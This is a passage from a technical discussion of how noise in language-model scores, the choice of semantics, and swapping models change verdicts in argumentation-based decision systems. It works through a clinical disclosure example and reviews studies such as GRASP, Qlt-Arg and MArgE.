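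If S and A in the relapse case attack each other and C is left out, DF-QuAD gives them final strengths of 0.483 and 0.310. The gap between them widens from 0.10 in base score to 0.17 in final strength. The cycle also amplifies error, since raising S's base score from 0.70 to 0.75 raises its final strength by 0.063. S still ends ahead exactly when it starts ahead, so if the two arguments also bear on a neutral root as before, the verdict flips in the same 8% of draws. Amplification is stronger when base scores are near 1. If both are 0.95, both arguments end at 0.487, but raising S's base score to 0.96 takes S to 0.545 and A to 0.432.

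Libman, Oren and Yun (2026) prove a related result in *Bases for Weighted Gradual Semantics and Inverse Problems in Argumentation Theory* for a family of semantics that use attacks but no supports. Small changes in the base scores produce only small changes in the final strengths, even when the graph has cycles. But a verdict set by a threshold can still change when a strength moves by a tiny amount.

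When λ is 1 or more, the strengths may still settle, but they aren't guaranteed to. In one of Potyka's examples, two arguments with base scores of 0.9 and 0.1 each attack themselves and support the other. Under both DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, the strengths end up alternating between two states. A program that stops after a fixed number of rounds would still return a strength for each argument, and the verdict could depend on whether it ran an odd or even number of rounds. The program should check that the strengths have settled and report that there is no verdict if they haven't.

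One remedy is to divide g by a constant κ before the influence step, so every argument has less effect. This lowers λ, and in Potyka's example it stops the jumping. But it also makes the semantics less open-minded, Potyka's term for being able to move a strength arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 with enough arguments. In another example, every argument has a base score of 0.9. Under quadratic energy, one attacker lowers its target to about 0.50 and ten lower it to 0.01. Under Euler-based semantics, which has a stronger guarantee of convergence, the target never falls below 0.81.

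Potyka concludes that guarantees of this kind reduce open-mindedness, which can be a serious problem for a decision system. If no argument in a DF-QuAD graph has more than four incoming links and no base score is exactly 0 or 1, κ = 4 guarantees convergence. A root with a base score of 0.70 then can't fall below 0.525, so no arguments could lead to rejection. The verdict is stable against noise in the arguments only because it doesn't depend on them.

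With a neutral root, κ doesn't change which side wins at the root, but it does weaken attacks further out. In the original relapse tree, κ = 2 would leave S at 0.63 when C scores 0.20, changing the verdict from reject to accept. Choosing κ therefore means choosing how much a rebuttal counts, even if a builder introduces it only to make the calculation settle.

Another remedy avoids this drawback by moving each strength only part of the way to its new value in every round. With very small steps, this becomes a continuous process. In Potyka's example, DF-QuAD still jumps back and forth when each step covers 80% of the distance, but settles at 50%. Potyka and Booth know of no graph on which the continuous version fails to settle, but they have no proof that it always does. When λ is 1 or more, the 1 / (1 − λ) limit on amplified noise doesn't apply either, so a builder has to measure the effect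 of noise by changing the scores and repeating the calculation.

Failure to settle isn't rare in experiments. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested existing gradual semantics on graphs converted from artificial sets of rules and assumptions, where they settled in only about 70% of cases. The paper's own semantics, which work on the assumptions directly, settled in about 90%. Alfano and colleagues' new semantics settled in at least 95% of cases on a different set of test graphs.

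Wang and Shen (2026), in *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, propose three semantics whose scores converge on every graph. They score each argument separately for acceptability and rejectability. Attackers raise an argument's rejectability but never push its acceptability below its base score. A root with a neutral base score of 0.5 would therefore always have an acceptability of at least 0.5, and a system that kept the usual threshold would accept every option. In the relapse case without C, the version that considers only the strongest argument on each side gives the root an acceptability of 0.71 and a rejectability of 0.375. The builder would need a new rule for turning these two scores into a verdict, and would need to test how noise affects that rule.

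## What grounded and preferred semantics do to the noise

Grounded and preferred semantics use no numbers. They work on a graph in which each attack is either present or absent, so a system that scores its arguments must first use the scores to decide which arguments and attacks to include. Noise in the scores can change the verdict only by changing that graph. Most small changes in a score therefore have no effect, but one can overturn the verdict if it moves the score past a cut-off or reverses the order of two scores.

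These semantics also have no supports, so the relapse case takes the same form as under Bench-Capon's approach, with S and A attacking each other and C attacking S. The verdict is accept if the semantics accepts S and reject if it accepts A. If it accepts neither, there is no decision. The scores are still 0.70 for S, 0.60 for A and 0.20 for C, each with independent noise of 0.05.

### Dropping weak arguments

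The simplest method is to delete every argument that scores below a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 always removes C, and both S and A stay in about 98% of draws. S and A attack each other, so grounded semantics accepts neither. In the other 2% of draws, A falls below 0.5 and the verdict is accept. When both arguments stay, preferred semantics gives one extension with S and one with A, so each argument is accepted credulously but not sceptically.

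A low flip rate can come from leaving cases undecided, and a system that never decided anything would have a flip rate of 0. The flip rate here is 2%, compared with the 8% to 29% that DF-QuAD produced with the same average scores. But grounded semantics would also give no decision if S scored 0.95 and A scored 0.55, because the cut-off discards the difference between two scores that both pass it. Builders should report the share of cases decided alongside the flip rate. They should also check what happens when there is no decision. Whoever sets the assistant to tell the family only after a verdict of accept has chosen to treat undecided cases as rejections.

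The choice of cut-off matters more here than the noise does:

| Cut-off | Accept | Reject | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 0% | 97.7% |
| 0.65 | 70.8% | 2.5% | 26.7% |

With a cut-off of 0.15, C usually stays in the graph. Nothing attacks it, so it defeats S completely despite its low score, and grounded semantics accepts A. At 0.65, the cut-off is halfway between the scores of S and A, and the verdict depends on which of them pass it.

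Cut-offs also make the verdict sensitive to shifts that affect every score equally. Suppose a new prompt lowers every score by 0.12, which leaves the gap between S and A unchanged. With a cut-off of 0.5, A now falls out of the graph in most draws while S usually stays, and the share of draws that end in accept rises from 2% to 62%.

### How far a change travels

Deleting one argument can change the status of arguments far away from it. Suppose six arguments form a chain in which X₁ attacks X₂, X₂ attacks X₃, and so on. Grounded semantics accepts X₁, X₃ and X₅ and rejects the rest. Without X₁, nothing attacks X₂, so grounded semantics accepts it, and every later status reverses too. DF-QuAD behaves differently, as the table shows for base scores of 0.5.

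| Argument | Grounded, with X₁ | Grounded, without X₁ | DF-QuAD, with X₁ | DF-QuAD, without X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ | rejected | accepted | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| X₃ | accepted | rejected | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| X₄ | rejected | accepted | 0.313 | 0.375 |
| X₅ | accepted | rejected | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| X₆ | rejected | accepted | 0.328 | 0.344 |

Under DF-QuAD, each link multiplies the change by the base score of the attacked argument, so here the effect halves at every step. An error of 0.05 in X₁ moves X₆ by less than 0.002. Under grounded semantics, the distance makes no difference. If X₁ scores 0.52 on average and the cut-off is 0.5, noise of 0.05 deletes it in about 34% of draws, and each deletion changes the status of all five other arguments.

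Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2010), in *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, call these long-range effects indirect attack when the path between two arguments contains an odd number of attacks, and indirect defence when the number is even. Such effects should not necessarily fade. If X₁ conclusively refutes X₂, X₂ is no longer a reason to doubt X₃, and X₃ should recover fully, but DF-QuAD raises its strength only from 0.250 to 0.375. Fading is much more sensible when X₁ is a guess that barely passed the cut-off.

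Deleting X₂ instead of X₁ doesn't change the status of the other five arguments, because grounded semantics had already rejected X₂. The same is true of any rejected argument in any graph, so under grounded semantics a builder can ignore noise that only adds or removes arguments the semantics would reject anyway.

### Letting the higher score win

A system can also keep every argument and use the scores to give each conflict a direction, so that the higher-scoring argument attacks the lower-scoring one. In the relapse case, S then attacks both A and C. Nothing attacks S, so grounded semantics accepts it and rejects the other two. C has no influence unless it outscores S, which practically never happens with a gap of 0.50 between them. The verdict flips only when A outscores S, which happens in about 8% of draws.

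With the same three scores, DF-QuAD rejected the option, and its verdict flipped in 29% of draws. The lower flip rate here comes from ignoring C. Even if C averaged 0.60, the verdict on the average scores would stay the same, whereas DF-QuAD and quadratic energy would both reject the option.

Using only the order of the scores helps when a shift affects them all. A prompt that raises every score by 0.10 changes no direction. A model that squeezes all its scores into the range above 0.9, which is a serious problem under DF-QuAD, also changes no direction as long as it keeps them in the same order. But a prompt that lowers S and raises A can still reverse the verdict.

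Reversing an attack is one way to handle an attacker that scores lower than its target. Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, compare four rules, which differ in how they treat one-way attacks such as C's attack on S. When two arguments attack each other, as S and A do, all four rules keep only the attack from the preferred argument. The table applies the four rules to the relapse case, where the argument with the higher score is preferred.

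| Rule for a one-way attack on a preferred argument | Grounded semantics accepts, at the average scores | Verdict | Share of draws with another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel it | S and C | accept | 8% |
| Reverse it | S | accept | 8% |
| Keep it | A and C | reject | practically 0% |
| Keep it and add the reverse attack | nothing | no decision | 8% |

The same scores and semantics thus give three different results. *The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022) describes cancelling as the most common rule, and ASPIC+, a well-known framework for building arguments from rules and premises, also uses it. The drawback of cancelling, as the table shows, is that with the attack gone, grounded semantics accepts both that telling the family could prevent serious harm and that the family could not prevent the harm.

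Kaci and colleagues object to reversal with the example of a parent who forbids television on a weekday evening because the child has classes. The child replies that the classes have been cancelled. If the parent's argument ranks higher, reversal lets it defeat the child's reply, even though the reply removes the reason for the ban. Like the child's reply, C is a factual claim that would remove the reason for telling the family.

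Keeping the attack lets such replies count, and it makes the verdict in the relapse case stable because C defeats S whatever the scores are. But C scores only 0.20, so a builder who adopts this rule needs another way to exclude replies that are probably false. A cut-off on their probability is one option, but it would add noise of its own.

### Ties and cycles

Models often answer in round numbers, so ties are common. If the system rounded the noisy scores in the relapse case to the nearest tenth, S and A would tie in about 22% of draws. Under all four rules, two arguments that attack each other and have equal scores keep both attacks. Grounded semantics then accepts neither, leaving the case undecided, unless another argument settles the conflict. A system can instead drop both attacks when scores tie, but grounded semantics may then accept both arguments even though they contradict each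 other. A builder should choose deliberately between these two ways of handling ties.

If no scores are tied and every conflict points from the higher score to the lower, grounded and preferred semantics give the same verdicts. Scores fall with every attack along a path, so the graph has no cycles. A finite graph without cycles contains an argument that nothing attacks. The same is true of any arguments left after each round of the grounded procedure, so no argument ends up undecided. Every preferred extension contains the grounded extension, and it cannot contain anything else because every other argument conflicts with the grounded extension. The grounded extension is therefore the only preferred extension. Cayrol and colleagues list this as known, along with the stronger result that a graph has only one preferred extension unless it contains a cycle with an even number of attacks. The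 smallest such cycle is two arguments that attack each other.

### Credibility scores in fact-checking

Qlt-Arg, the second method in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, uses scores in this way to check claims against retrieved documents. A language model labels pairs of evidence items as supporting each other, contradicting each other or neither. Another model gives each item a credibility score. When two items contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. If their scores tie, neither attacks the other, so grounded semantics can accept both. The language model then receives all the evidence, the credibility scores and a list of the accepted items, and gives the final answer.

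One test question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A report's headline described a burn, but its body attributed the injury to vomiting. The body scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body attacked the headline, and the model correctly answered no. Without the scores and the list, it had answered yes. Independent noise of 0.05 in each score would reverse this attack in about 0.1% of draws, and noise of 0.11, the earlier figure for paraphrases, would reverse it in about 8%.

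Most of the graphs had no attacks for noise to reverse. With ten retrieved items per question, the grounded extension contained all the evidence in 73.11% of cases on the dataset CONFACT, 81.91% on AVeriTeC and 93.50% on DeepFact-Bench. This is only possible in a graph without attacks, because an extension can't contain both ends of an attack. Either the model found no contradictions or the contradictory items had equal scores, and the published figures don't separate the two. The acceptance list is very stable if the labels don't change and tied scores stay tied, but it doesn't help tell the items apart because it includes all of them. If exact ties between contradictory items are common, the list is also fragile, because a change of 0.01 in one of the tied scores creates an attack and removes an item.

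The list helped only when combined with the scores. On CONFACT, the language model was right 78.23% of the time with neither, 78.52% with the scores alone, 76.72% with the list alone and 80.33% with both. A variant of the method uses the scores and the list only when the grounded extension excludes something; otherwise, the model answers from the evidence alone. The variant raised accuracy on DeepFact-Bench from 81.0% to 87.5% with five items per question, but lowered it on CONFACT from 80.33% to 78.40% with ten. Under this variant, breaking a single tie can change whether the model uses the scores and the list.

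On the debate datasets, Qnt-Arg reached 78.4% with DF-QuAD, while Qlt-Arg reached 75.4% using the same arguments. Deciding who won a debate probably depends on how much each argument contributed, which a list of accepted arguments doesn't record. In both uses of Qlt-Arg, a language model makes a new judgement at the last step, so the answer can vary even if the graph and its extension stay the same.

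### Tolerating some attacks

*Weighted argument systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) gives each attack a positive weight, which expresses how reluctant a reasoner should be to disregard it. The reasoner may discard any set of attacks whose total weight is at most an inconsistency budget β, and then computes the grounded extension of what remains. Different discarded sets can lead to different grounded extensions, so one budget can allow several. Dunne and colleagues prefer the extensions that need the smallest budget.

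Suppose the weight of each attack in the relapse case is the attacker's score. Without C, accepting S requires a budget of 0.60 to discard A's attack, and accepting A requires 0.70 to discard S's attack. S requires the smaller budget, and the verdict flips in the usual 8% of draws. When C joins the graph, it defeats S, so accepting A requires no budget, while accepting S now requires 0.80. Accepting A requires no budget however low C scores, so the solution with the smallest budget is always to reject the option.

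A fixed budget gives a less one-sided result but acts as another cut-off. With a budget of 0.25, the system can usually discard C's attack, which returns S and A to deadlock. A then belongs to one of the two grounded extensions. In the 16% of draws in which C scores above 0.25, the system must keep the attack, and A belongs to the only grounded extension.

A small increase in the budget can greatly increase the number of accepted arguments, and *Inconsistency Tolerance in Weighted Argument Systems* (Dunne, Hunter and colleagues, 2009) suggests looking for such discontinuities. In the paper's main example, grounded semantics accepts none of eight arguments when the budget is 0. A budget of 1 adds an extension with four of them, a budget of 2 adds one with the other four, and a budget of 3 adds another with six arguments, two of which attack each other in the original graph.

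*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) applies budgets to machine ethics. In one example, three arguments attack each other in a circle. One attack has a weight of 4, and the other two have a combined weight of 3. A budget of 3 lets the system discard either or both of the lighter attacks. Breaking the circle at any point settles the status of all three arguments. If noise lowered the heaviest weight from 4 to 3, the system could break the circle there instead and accept a different pair of arguments.

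A budget may be most useful here as a measure of how secure a verdict is. In a medical example from the 2009 paper, the argument that the patient will die in theatre attacks the option of immediate bypass surgery. Two further arguments attack that one: the patient will die within a week without surgery, and the patient will have impaired heart function. The weight of each attack is the attacker's probability multiplied by a penalty for how bad the outcome would be. The weights are 0.5 × 100 = 50 for death in theatre, 0.9 × 99.9, or about 89.9, for death without surgery, and 1 × 5 = 5 for impaired heart function.

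Grounded semantics accepts surgery, and surgery stays in every grounded extension until the budget reaches 94.9, which is enough to discard both attacks on the argument about death in theatre. If the probability of death without surgery were only 0.1, a budget of about 15 would be enough. This margin changes smoothly, although the verdict does not. Lowering the probability from 0.90 to 0.85 reduces the margin from 94.9 to 89.9. In the relapse case, the margin for rejecting the option is only 0.20, which is C's score, so a builder can see that a verdict that looks secure depends on a weak argument.

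Computing the margin can be slow in large graphs. Finding one grounded extension takes polynomial time, but Dunne and colleagues prove in the 2009 paper that checking whether an argument belongs to every grounded extension within a budget is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a counterexample is quick to check once found, but no known method can find one in less than exponential time in the worst case.

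### Treating near-ties as unknown

When noise could reverse the order of two arguments' scores, a builder can record the direction of their conflict as unknown and test whether the verdict is the same either way. *A Note on Rich Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, 2020) provides a suitable formalism that covers three kinds of uncertainty. An argument may or may not belong in the graph, as when its score is near a cut-off. An attack may or may not exist, as when the cancelling rule might remove it. The direction of a conflict may be unknown, as when the two arguments have nearly equal scores.

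A completion is an ordinary graph obtained by settling every doubt. A conflict of unknown direction can be settled as an attack in either direction or in both. An argument is necessarily accepted if the semantics accepts it in every completion, and possibly accepted if the semantics accepts it in at least one. Mailly and Rossit (2020), in *Stability in Abstract Argumentation*, call a graph stable with respect to an argument if the semantics accepts that argument in all completions or in none. They defined stability for debates in which new arguments may still arrive, but the definition also applies to a model that writes C in some runs and not in others.

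In the relapse case, the gap between S and A has a standard deviation of about 0.07. A builder might treat any gap below twice that, or 0.14, as too small to give a direction. The direction between S and A is then unknown, because their gap is 0.10, while the direction between S and C is clear, because their gap is 0.50. Under the reversal rule, grounded semantics accepts S in one completion, A and C in another, and nothing in the third. The system should therefore report that there is no stable verdict.

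Other near-ties leave the verdict stable. Suppose the notes also support an argument D, "the patient later agreed that the family could be told", which attacks A and scores 0.95. Grounded semantics then rejects A and accepts S in all three completions, even though the scores of S and A are as close as before.

Verdicts still vary under this test. If the builder scores the arguments once and D is absent, the gap between S and A exceeds 0.14 in about 29% of draws, which gives a verdict of accept. The gap is too small to decide in 71%, and the verdict is reject in only about 0.03%. The test replaces most flips between accept and reject with changes between accept and "not settled", which is an improvement if the system hands unsettled cases to a person. Averaging 16 independent scores for each argument reduces the threshold to about 0.035, and nearly every average would then give a clear accept.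 The threshold should also allow for variation between prompts.

### What the test costs

With k conflicts of unknown direction, there are 3ᵏ completions. Six conflicts give 729, which a program can check almost instantly under grounded semantics, but twenty give about 3.5 billion. Mailly shows that checking necessary acceptance under grounded semantics is coNP-complete when all three kinds of doubt are allowed. Checking necessary sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is harder still, but it is in the same complexity class as checking sceptical acceptance in a single graph with no doubts. Mailly and Rossit point to existing software that handles incomplete frameworks with a SAT solver, a program that searches efficiently for ways to satisfy logical conditions.

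Two results about removing attacks can make the search much shorter. Amgoud and Vesic (2020), in *Dung's semantics satisfy attack removal monotonicity*, prove that removing an attack on an argument never worsens that argument's status under grounded or preferred semantics. So if the only doubts concern attacks on S, the builder can include them all and check once. If S is still accepted, it is accepted in every completion. The guarantee covers only the argument under attack. In the relapse case without preferences, removing C's attack on S helps S but removes A from the grounded extension.

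The other result, which Kaci and colleagues report, is that adding preferences under the rule that keeps one-way attacks never removes an argument from the grounded extension. This rule only deletes one direction of a mutual attack. If grounded semantics accepts one of two arguments that attack each other, it must already have rejected the other because of some third argument, so its acceptance of the first doesn't depend on the attack that the preference deletes. The relapse case shows that the cancelling rule lacks this property, although Kaci and colleagues list it as having it. Without preferences, grounded semantics accepts A and C. Preferring S to C cancels C's attack, and A is no longer accepted.

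This gives a fast test when only the directions of attacks are uncertain. The builder represents each near-tie as a mutual attack and computes the grounded extension once. Every argument in that extension stays accepted however the near-ties are resolved. The graph with all the mutual attacks is also a completion, so the test finds every necessarily accepted argument. The slower search is needed only for arguments near a cut-off, for attacks that might vanish, or to show that an argument is accepted in no completion.

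The fast test can be too cautious if exact ties are impossible. In the earlier example, where X and Y attack each other, both attack Z, and Z attacks W, the grounded extension is empty. But whichever of X and Y scores higher defeats Z, so grounded semantics accepts W under either order. W is also sceptically accepted under preferred semantics in the graph with the mutual attack, so testing for that would catch this case, but the test isn't safe in general. Kaci and colleagues give a graph of three arguments whose only preferred extension contains a single argument, and adding a preference makes the preferred extension empty.

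Completions can also include combinations of directions that no set of scores could produce. If three arguments all conflict with each other and no scores tie, there are eight ways to choose the directions but only six ways to order the scores. The other two are cycles, in which X would have to score above Y, Y above Z and Z above X, or the reverse. *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation* (Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cycles and examines whether any ordering of the arguments can produce a given result. In most of the cases it covers, this question can be answered in polynomial time.

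Under the reversal rule, some ordering of the arguments produces a given verdict if accepted arguments conflict only with rejected ones, every rejected argument conflicts with an accepted one, and every connected group of undecided arguments contains a cycle. In the relapse case, accepting only S meets these conditions, and so does accepting A and C, so the verdict depends entirely on the scores. If no ordering could produce the opposite verdict, neither could noise in the scores, and the builder would not need to estimate the size of the noise.

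When the verdict isn't stable, the builder has to decide which doubts to resolve by collecting more scores. Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, call a doubt relevant if it determines whether a given set of arguments is an extension in at least one way of settling all the other doubts. With D in the graph, the direction of the conflict between S and A is irrelevant, because D and S form the grounded extension in every completion. Without D, that direction is the only relevant doubt, and more scores for C wouldn't help. Xiong and Zhang found fast methods for identifying relevant doubts under several semantics, but not under grounded or preferred semantics. For the small graphs that language models usually produce, a program can settle each doubt in turn and check whether the extension changes.

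## What happens when the model or the semantics is swapped

A verdict that is stable under repeated scoring may still change when a provider retires the model or a builder adopts another semantics. Formal aggregation might reduce the effect of changing models. If different models agree on small, local judgements, a fixed formula could turn those judgements into similar results. The most direct test of this idea concerns rankings of arguments rather than verdicts.

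### Ranking arguments by their attacks

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for a model to rank the arguments in a debate. In the first, the model reads the whole debate and writes a ranking. In the second, it reads the arguments two at a time and scores how strongly each attacks the other, from 0 to 1. A formula then computes the ranking from the scores for every pair.

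The formula has no base scores. Let wᵢⱼ be the score for argument i's attack on argument j. An argument k defends j if it attacks one of j's attackers, and the strength of that defence is dₖⱼ = Σᵢ wₖᵢwᵢⱼ. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and the program recalculates all the strengths until they settle:

new sⱼ = (1 + 0.6 × Σₖ dₖⱼsₖ) / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢⱼsᵢ).

Each round moves a strength 90% of the way to its new value, which affects how the strengths settle but not where.

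Suppose that in the relapse case S and A attack each other, with each attack scoring 0.5. Both end at 0.73. If C attacks S with a score of 0.8, S falls to 0.43 and A rises to 1.02, because S's attack on A is now weaker and C counts as A's defender. The calculation doesn't represent how much harm or confidentiality matters. Without C, the order of S and A depends only on which of their two attacks the model scores higher.

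Misra and colleagues tested both methods on 300 debates about 50 motions, such as whether to break up technology monopolies. Language models wrote all 7,000 arguments. Fifty of the debates had 40 arguments each, written independently of each other, and the other 250 had 20 each, written in alternating turns. Six other models acted as judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.2 Chat and MiMo-V2-Flash. The table shows how well the judges' rankings agreed. The first figure in each cell is for the independent arguments and the second is for the turn-based debates.

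| Method | Kendall's tau between judges | Overlap of the top three | Correlation with total incoming attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.337, 0.309 | 0.385, 0.410 | −0.007, 0.071 |
| Direct ranking, with a definition of strength | 0.393, 0.064 | 0.208, 0.251 | – |
| GRASP | 0.623, 0.626 | 0.509, 0.487 | −0.955, −0.960 |
| GRASP, attack scores scaled down | 0.604, 0.607 | 0.528, 0.525 | −1.000, −0.998 |

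Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of arguments that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A rise from 0.337 to 0.623 means that two judges order 81% of pairs the same way, up from 67%. The improvement is smaller at the top of the ranking, so a system that acts only on the strongest few arguments would benefit less. When judges ranked arguments directly, giving them a definition of strength did not improve agreement much for independent arguments, and it made agreement much worse in turn-based debates.

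### Where the extra agreement comes from

The improvement could come from the argumentation rule, which credits an argument for its defenders, or from adding up many small judgements. The last column of the table supports the second explanation, because GRASP's ranking is nearly the same as ordering the arguments from least to most total incoming attack.

The variant with scaled-down scores makes this clearer. The strength of a defence is the product of two attack scores, so scaling the scores down shrinks defences faster than attacks. The resulting ranking is almost the same as ranking by total attack, yet it keeps more than nine tenths of the improvement over direct ranking. When Misra and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the most agreement, the best ones weighted defence at 0.25 instead of 0.6, but agreement changed by no more than 0.001.

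Adding many scores should help. Each argument's total contains 39 attack scores in the larger debates and 19 in the smaller ones. If the errors in these scores are independent and similar in size, the error in an average of 39 scores has a standard deviation about 6.2 times smaller than the error in a single score. A direct ranking has no such averaging, but it takes only one request, while pairwise scoring takes 1,560 for 40 arguments and 380 for 20. A fairer comparison would average many direct rankings from each judge, but the direct baselines use only one each.

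An appendix compares GRASP with simpler formulas, but only on small artificial graphs and random ones, with no judges involved. It tests whether each formula satisfies constraints such as ranking a defended argument above a countered attacker. GRASP violated 0.3% of the constraints, a version without the defence term violated 7.1%, and ordering by total attack violated 22.8%. The constraints follow from Misra and colleagues' own definition of a strong argument, so the result confirms that the formula implements that definition. This is a reason to prefer GRASP if defence should count, but it doesn't show that counting defence makes different models agree.

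### Similar scores, different graphs

The judges' attack scores were already similar, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.95 for most pairs of judges. Judges with more similar scores tended to produce more similar rankings. Some of the similarity is probably because it is easy to judge that arguments on opposite sides attack each other and arguments on the same side do not.

The scores also partly reflect real rebuttals. On 12 pages from a debating website, where editors had paired each point with a counterpoint, the judges gave the paired counterpoint an average attack score of 0.756, compared with 0.382 for other arguments on the page. However, the paired counterpoint was the strongest attacker for only 23% of the points.

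Despite high correlations, the judges' scores could produce different graphs. In a debate about technology monopolies, Misra and colleagues kept only attacks that scored above 0.6, and the six resulting graphs differed visibly. Even before the cut-off, some judges gave a positive attack score to more than 95% of the ordered pairs, while others gave one to only 50% to 65%. GRASP can handle these differences because it uses the scores directly. Grounded semantics needs a list of attacks, so using a fixed cut-off to obtain that list would give it a different graph for each model.

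### What the judges agree about

Agreement between models is useful only if they agree about something that matters for the decision. GRASP can rank a side issue near the top because it is uncontested. For a motion to give young people's votes more weight, one of the 40 arguments for and against was that blockchain platforms could keep such an election secure. GRASP placed this argument in favour between first and third for all six judges, but the judges placed it between 17th and 39th when they ranked the arguments directly. The opposing arguments hardly attacked it, probably because few of them concerned voting technology.

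Misra and colleagues state that GRASP does not measure truth or persuasiveness. They also tested it on online debates in which people had voted for the more convincing side. The side with the higher total strength won the vote in 49.3% of 5,717 debates, and the correlation between the difference in strength and the margin of the vote was −0.009. Always picking the side against the motion would have done better, since that side won 59% of the debates in the full set. This test is weak evidence about the six judges, though, because the attack scores came from RoBERTa, an older and much smaller classifier.

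Someone also has to turn a ranking of the arguments into a decision to accept or reject, for instance by adding up the strengths on each side, and a small change in the strengths can reverse that decision. If a verdict depended on the order of one typical pair, as the relapse case depends on S and A, two models using GRASP would still disagree in about 19% of cases, and more often if the pair were close. Nobody has repeated the experiment with verdicts as the outcome.

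### Three semantics and a feeding robot

Changing the semantics requires no new scores, so its effect is easier to isolate. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* changes the semantics for the robot that must choose between feeding a patient slowly and feeding them fast. Six arguments bear on the choice, including the risk that the patient will have trouble swallowing, the boredom of a slow meal, and the time a slow meal takes from a niece's visit.

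The base scores come from a person who orders the arguments by importance and marks the gaps that are especially large, because people find this easier than giving numbers. The most important arguments have a distance d of 1. Each ordinary step down adds 1 to the distance, and each large step adds more, for example 3. If D is the distance of the least important arguments, the formula is

base score = low + (high − low) × (D − d) / (D − 1),

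where the builder chooses the lowest and highest scores. Suppose a person puts safety far above relaxation and relaxation a little above enjoyment. With scores from 0.2 to 0.8, the safety arguments get 0.80, the relaxation arguments 0.35 and the enjoyment arguments 0.20.

An ordering avoids noise in individual numbers but can make scores jump. If the same person called the first gap ordinary instead of large, relaxation would rise from 0.35 to 0.50. An argument's score can also change when nobody has changed their mind about it. Adding a seventh argument one step below enjoyment would raise relaxation from 0.35 to 0.44 and enjoyment from 0.20 to 0.32, because the new argument takes the lowest score.

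The researchers drew 30,000 random combinations of orderings and settings, kept both options neutral, and recorded which option each semantics preferred. Cohen's kappa, shown in brackets, corrects agreement for chance, much as Krippendorff's alpha does.

| Pair of semantics | Score range centred on 0.5 | Range not necessarily centred |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic energy and Euler-based | 98% (0.96) | 96% (0.92) |
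| Quadratic energy and DF-QuAD | 85% (0.65) | 81% (0.52) |
| Euler-based and DF-QuAD | 84% (0.62) | 81% (0.52) |

Without noise, replacing DF-QuAD with quadratic energy changed the robot's choice in 15% of the centred samples. This figure applies to one small graph and random orderings, and real preferences may produce more or fewer close decisions. In each of the paper's eight worked examples, the robot chooses the same pace under all three semantics.

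The pattern follows from how the semantics combine arguments. Quadratic energy and Euler-based semantics add strengths, while DF-QuAD multiplies their shortfalls from 1. Suppose one option has two supporters at 0.50 and the other has a single supporter at 0.80. The sums are 1.00 and 0.80, so the two additive semantics rank the first option higher. DF-QuAD combines the pair into 0.75 and ranks the second higher. When the options are neutral, the additive semantics can make different choices only if some arguments attack or support other arguments. The paper reports that DF-QuAD diverges most when the score range is extreme, because scores near 1 then dominate.

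The paper recommends DF-QuAD for safety-critical settings in which the most important arguments should be decisive, quadratic energy as a compromise, and Euler-based semantics when some priorities are not negotiable. It also warns that DF-QuAD may be less robust to noisy preferences, but the experiment doesn't test this. The random samples are unrelated to each other, so they show how often two semantics disagree, not how often the choice under either one would change if a person's ordering changed slightly. A test would need to make small changes to each ordering and count how often the choice changes under each semantics.

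Changing the semantics can also affect accuracy. Ng and colleagues replaced DF-QuAD with quadratic energy in MArgE, their system for checking factual claims. Accuracy changed by at most 1.4 percentage points with a neutral root, but fell by 2.8 to 5.8 points with an estimated root. A 5.8-point fall means at least 5.8% of the verdicts changed, and possibly more, because corrections offset some of the new errors. The difference probably arises because an estimated root needs a much stronger net attack or support to change sides under quadratic energy.

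### Pooling several models

A builder can use several models at once instead of relying on one that may be replaced. In MArgE, three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini, each write up to three arguments about a claim. At depth 2, they also write up to three about each of those arguments. The system joins the three trees at the root, either keeping every argument or merging those with similar meanings, and GPT-4o mini scores the result. Ng and colleagues compared this with a majority vote among the three models' separate trees, also scored by GPT-4o mini. The table gives accuracy at depth 1 on the claims adapted by Freedman and colleagues.

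| Method | Root | Misconceptions | Several steps of reasoning | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among three trees | neutral | 0.683 | 0.661 | 0.568 |
| One pooled tree | neutral | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.580 |
| Vote among three trees | estimated | 0.823 | 0.782 | 0.682 |
| One pooled tree | estimated | 0.837 | 0.797 | 0.715 |
| GPT-4o mini judging the claim itself | – | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.760 |

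Pooling beat voting in every comparison, here and at depth 2, by 1.0 to 6.4 points. The smaller gains are uncertain because accuracy varied by about a point between runs and the pooled figures come from whichever way of joining the trees did better. Estimating the root added much more, 13 points on average, so most of the system's accuracy seems to come from GPT-4o mini's own estimate of the claim. On the medical claims, GPT-4o mini was less accurate with the extra arguments than when it answered alone.

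MArgE pools arguments from several models, but GPT-4o mini scores them all, so an update that makes it give higher scores would change every score in the tree. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2026) pools the scores as well. Each agent builds and scores its own tree about whether a future event will happen. The system merges two arguments if they attack or support the same parent and their semantic similarity is at least 0.5, and it gives the merged argument the average or maximum of their scores. Averaging over several models should reduce a shift that affects only one of them, which repeated runs of a single model can't do.

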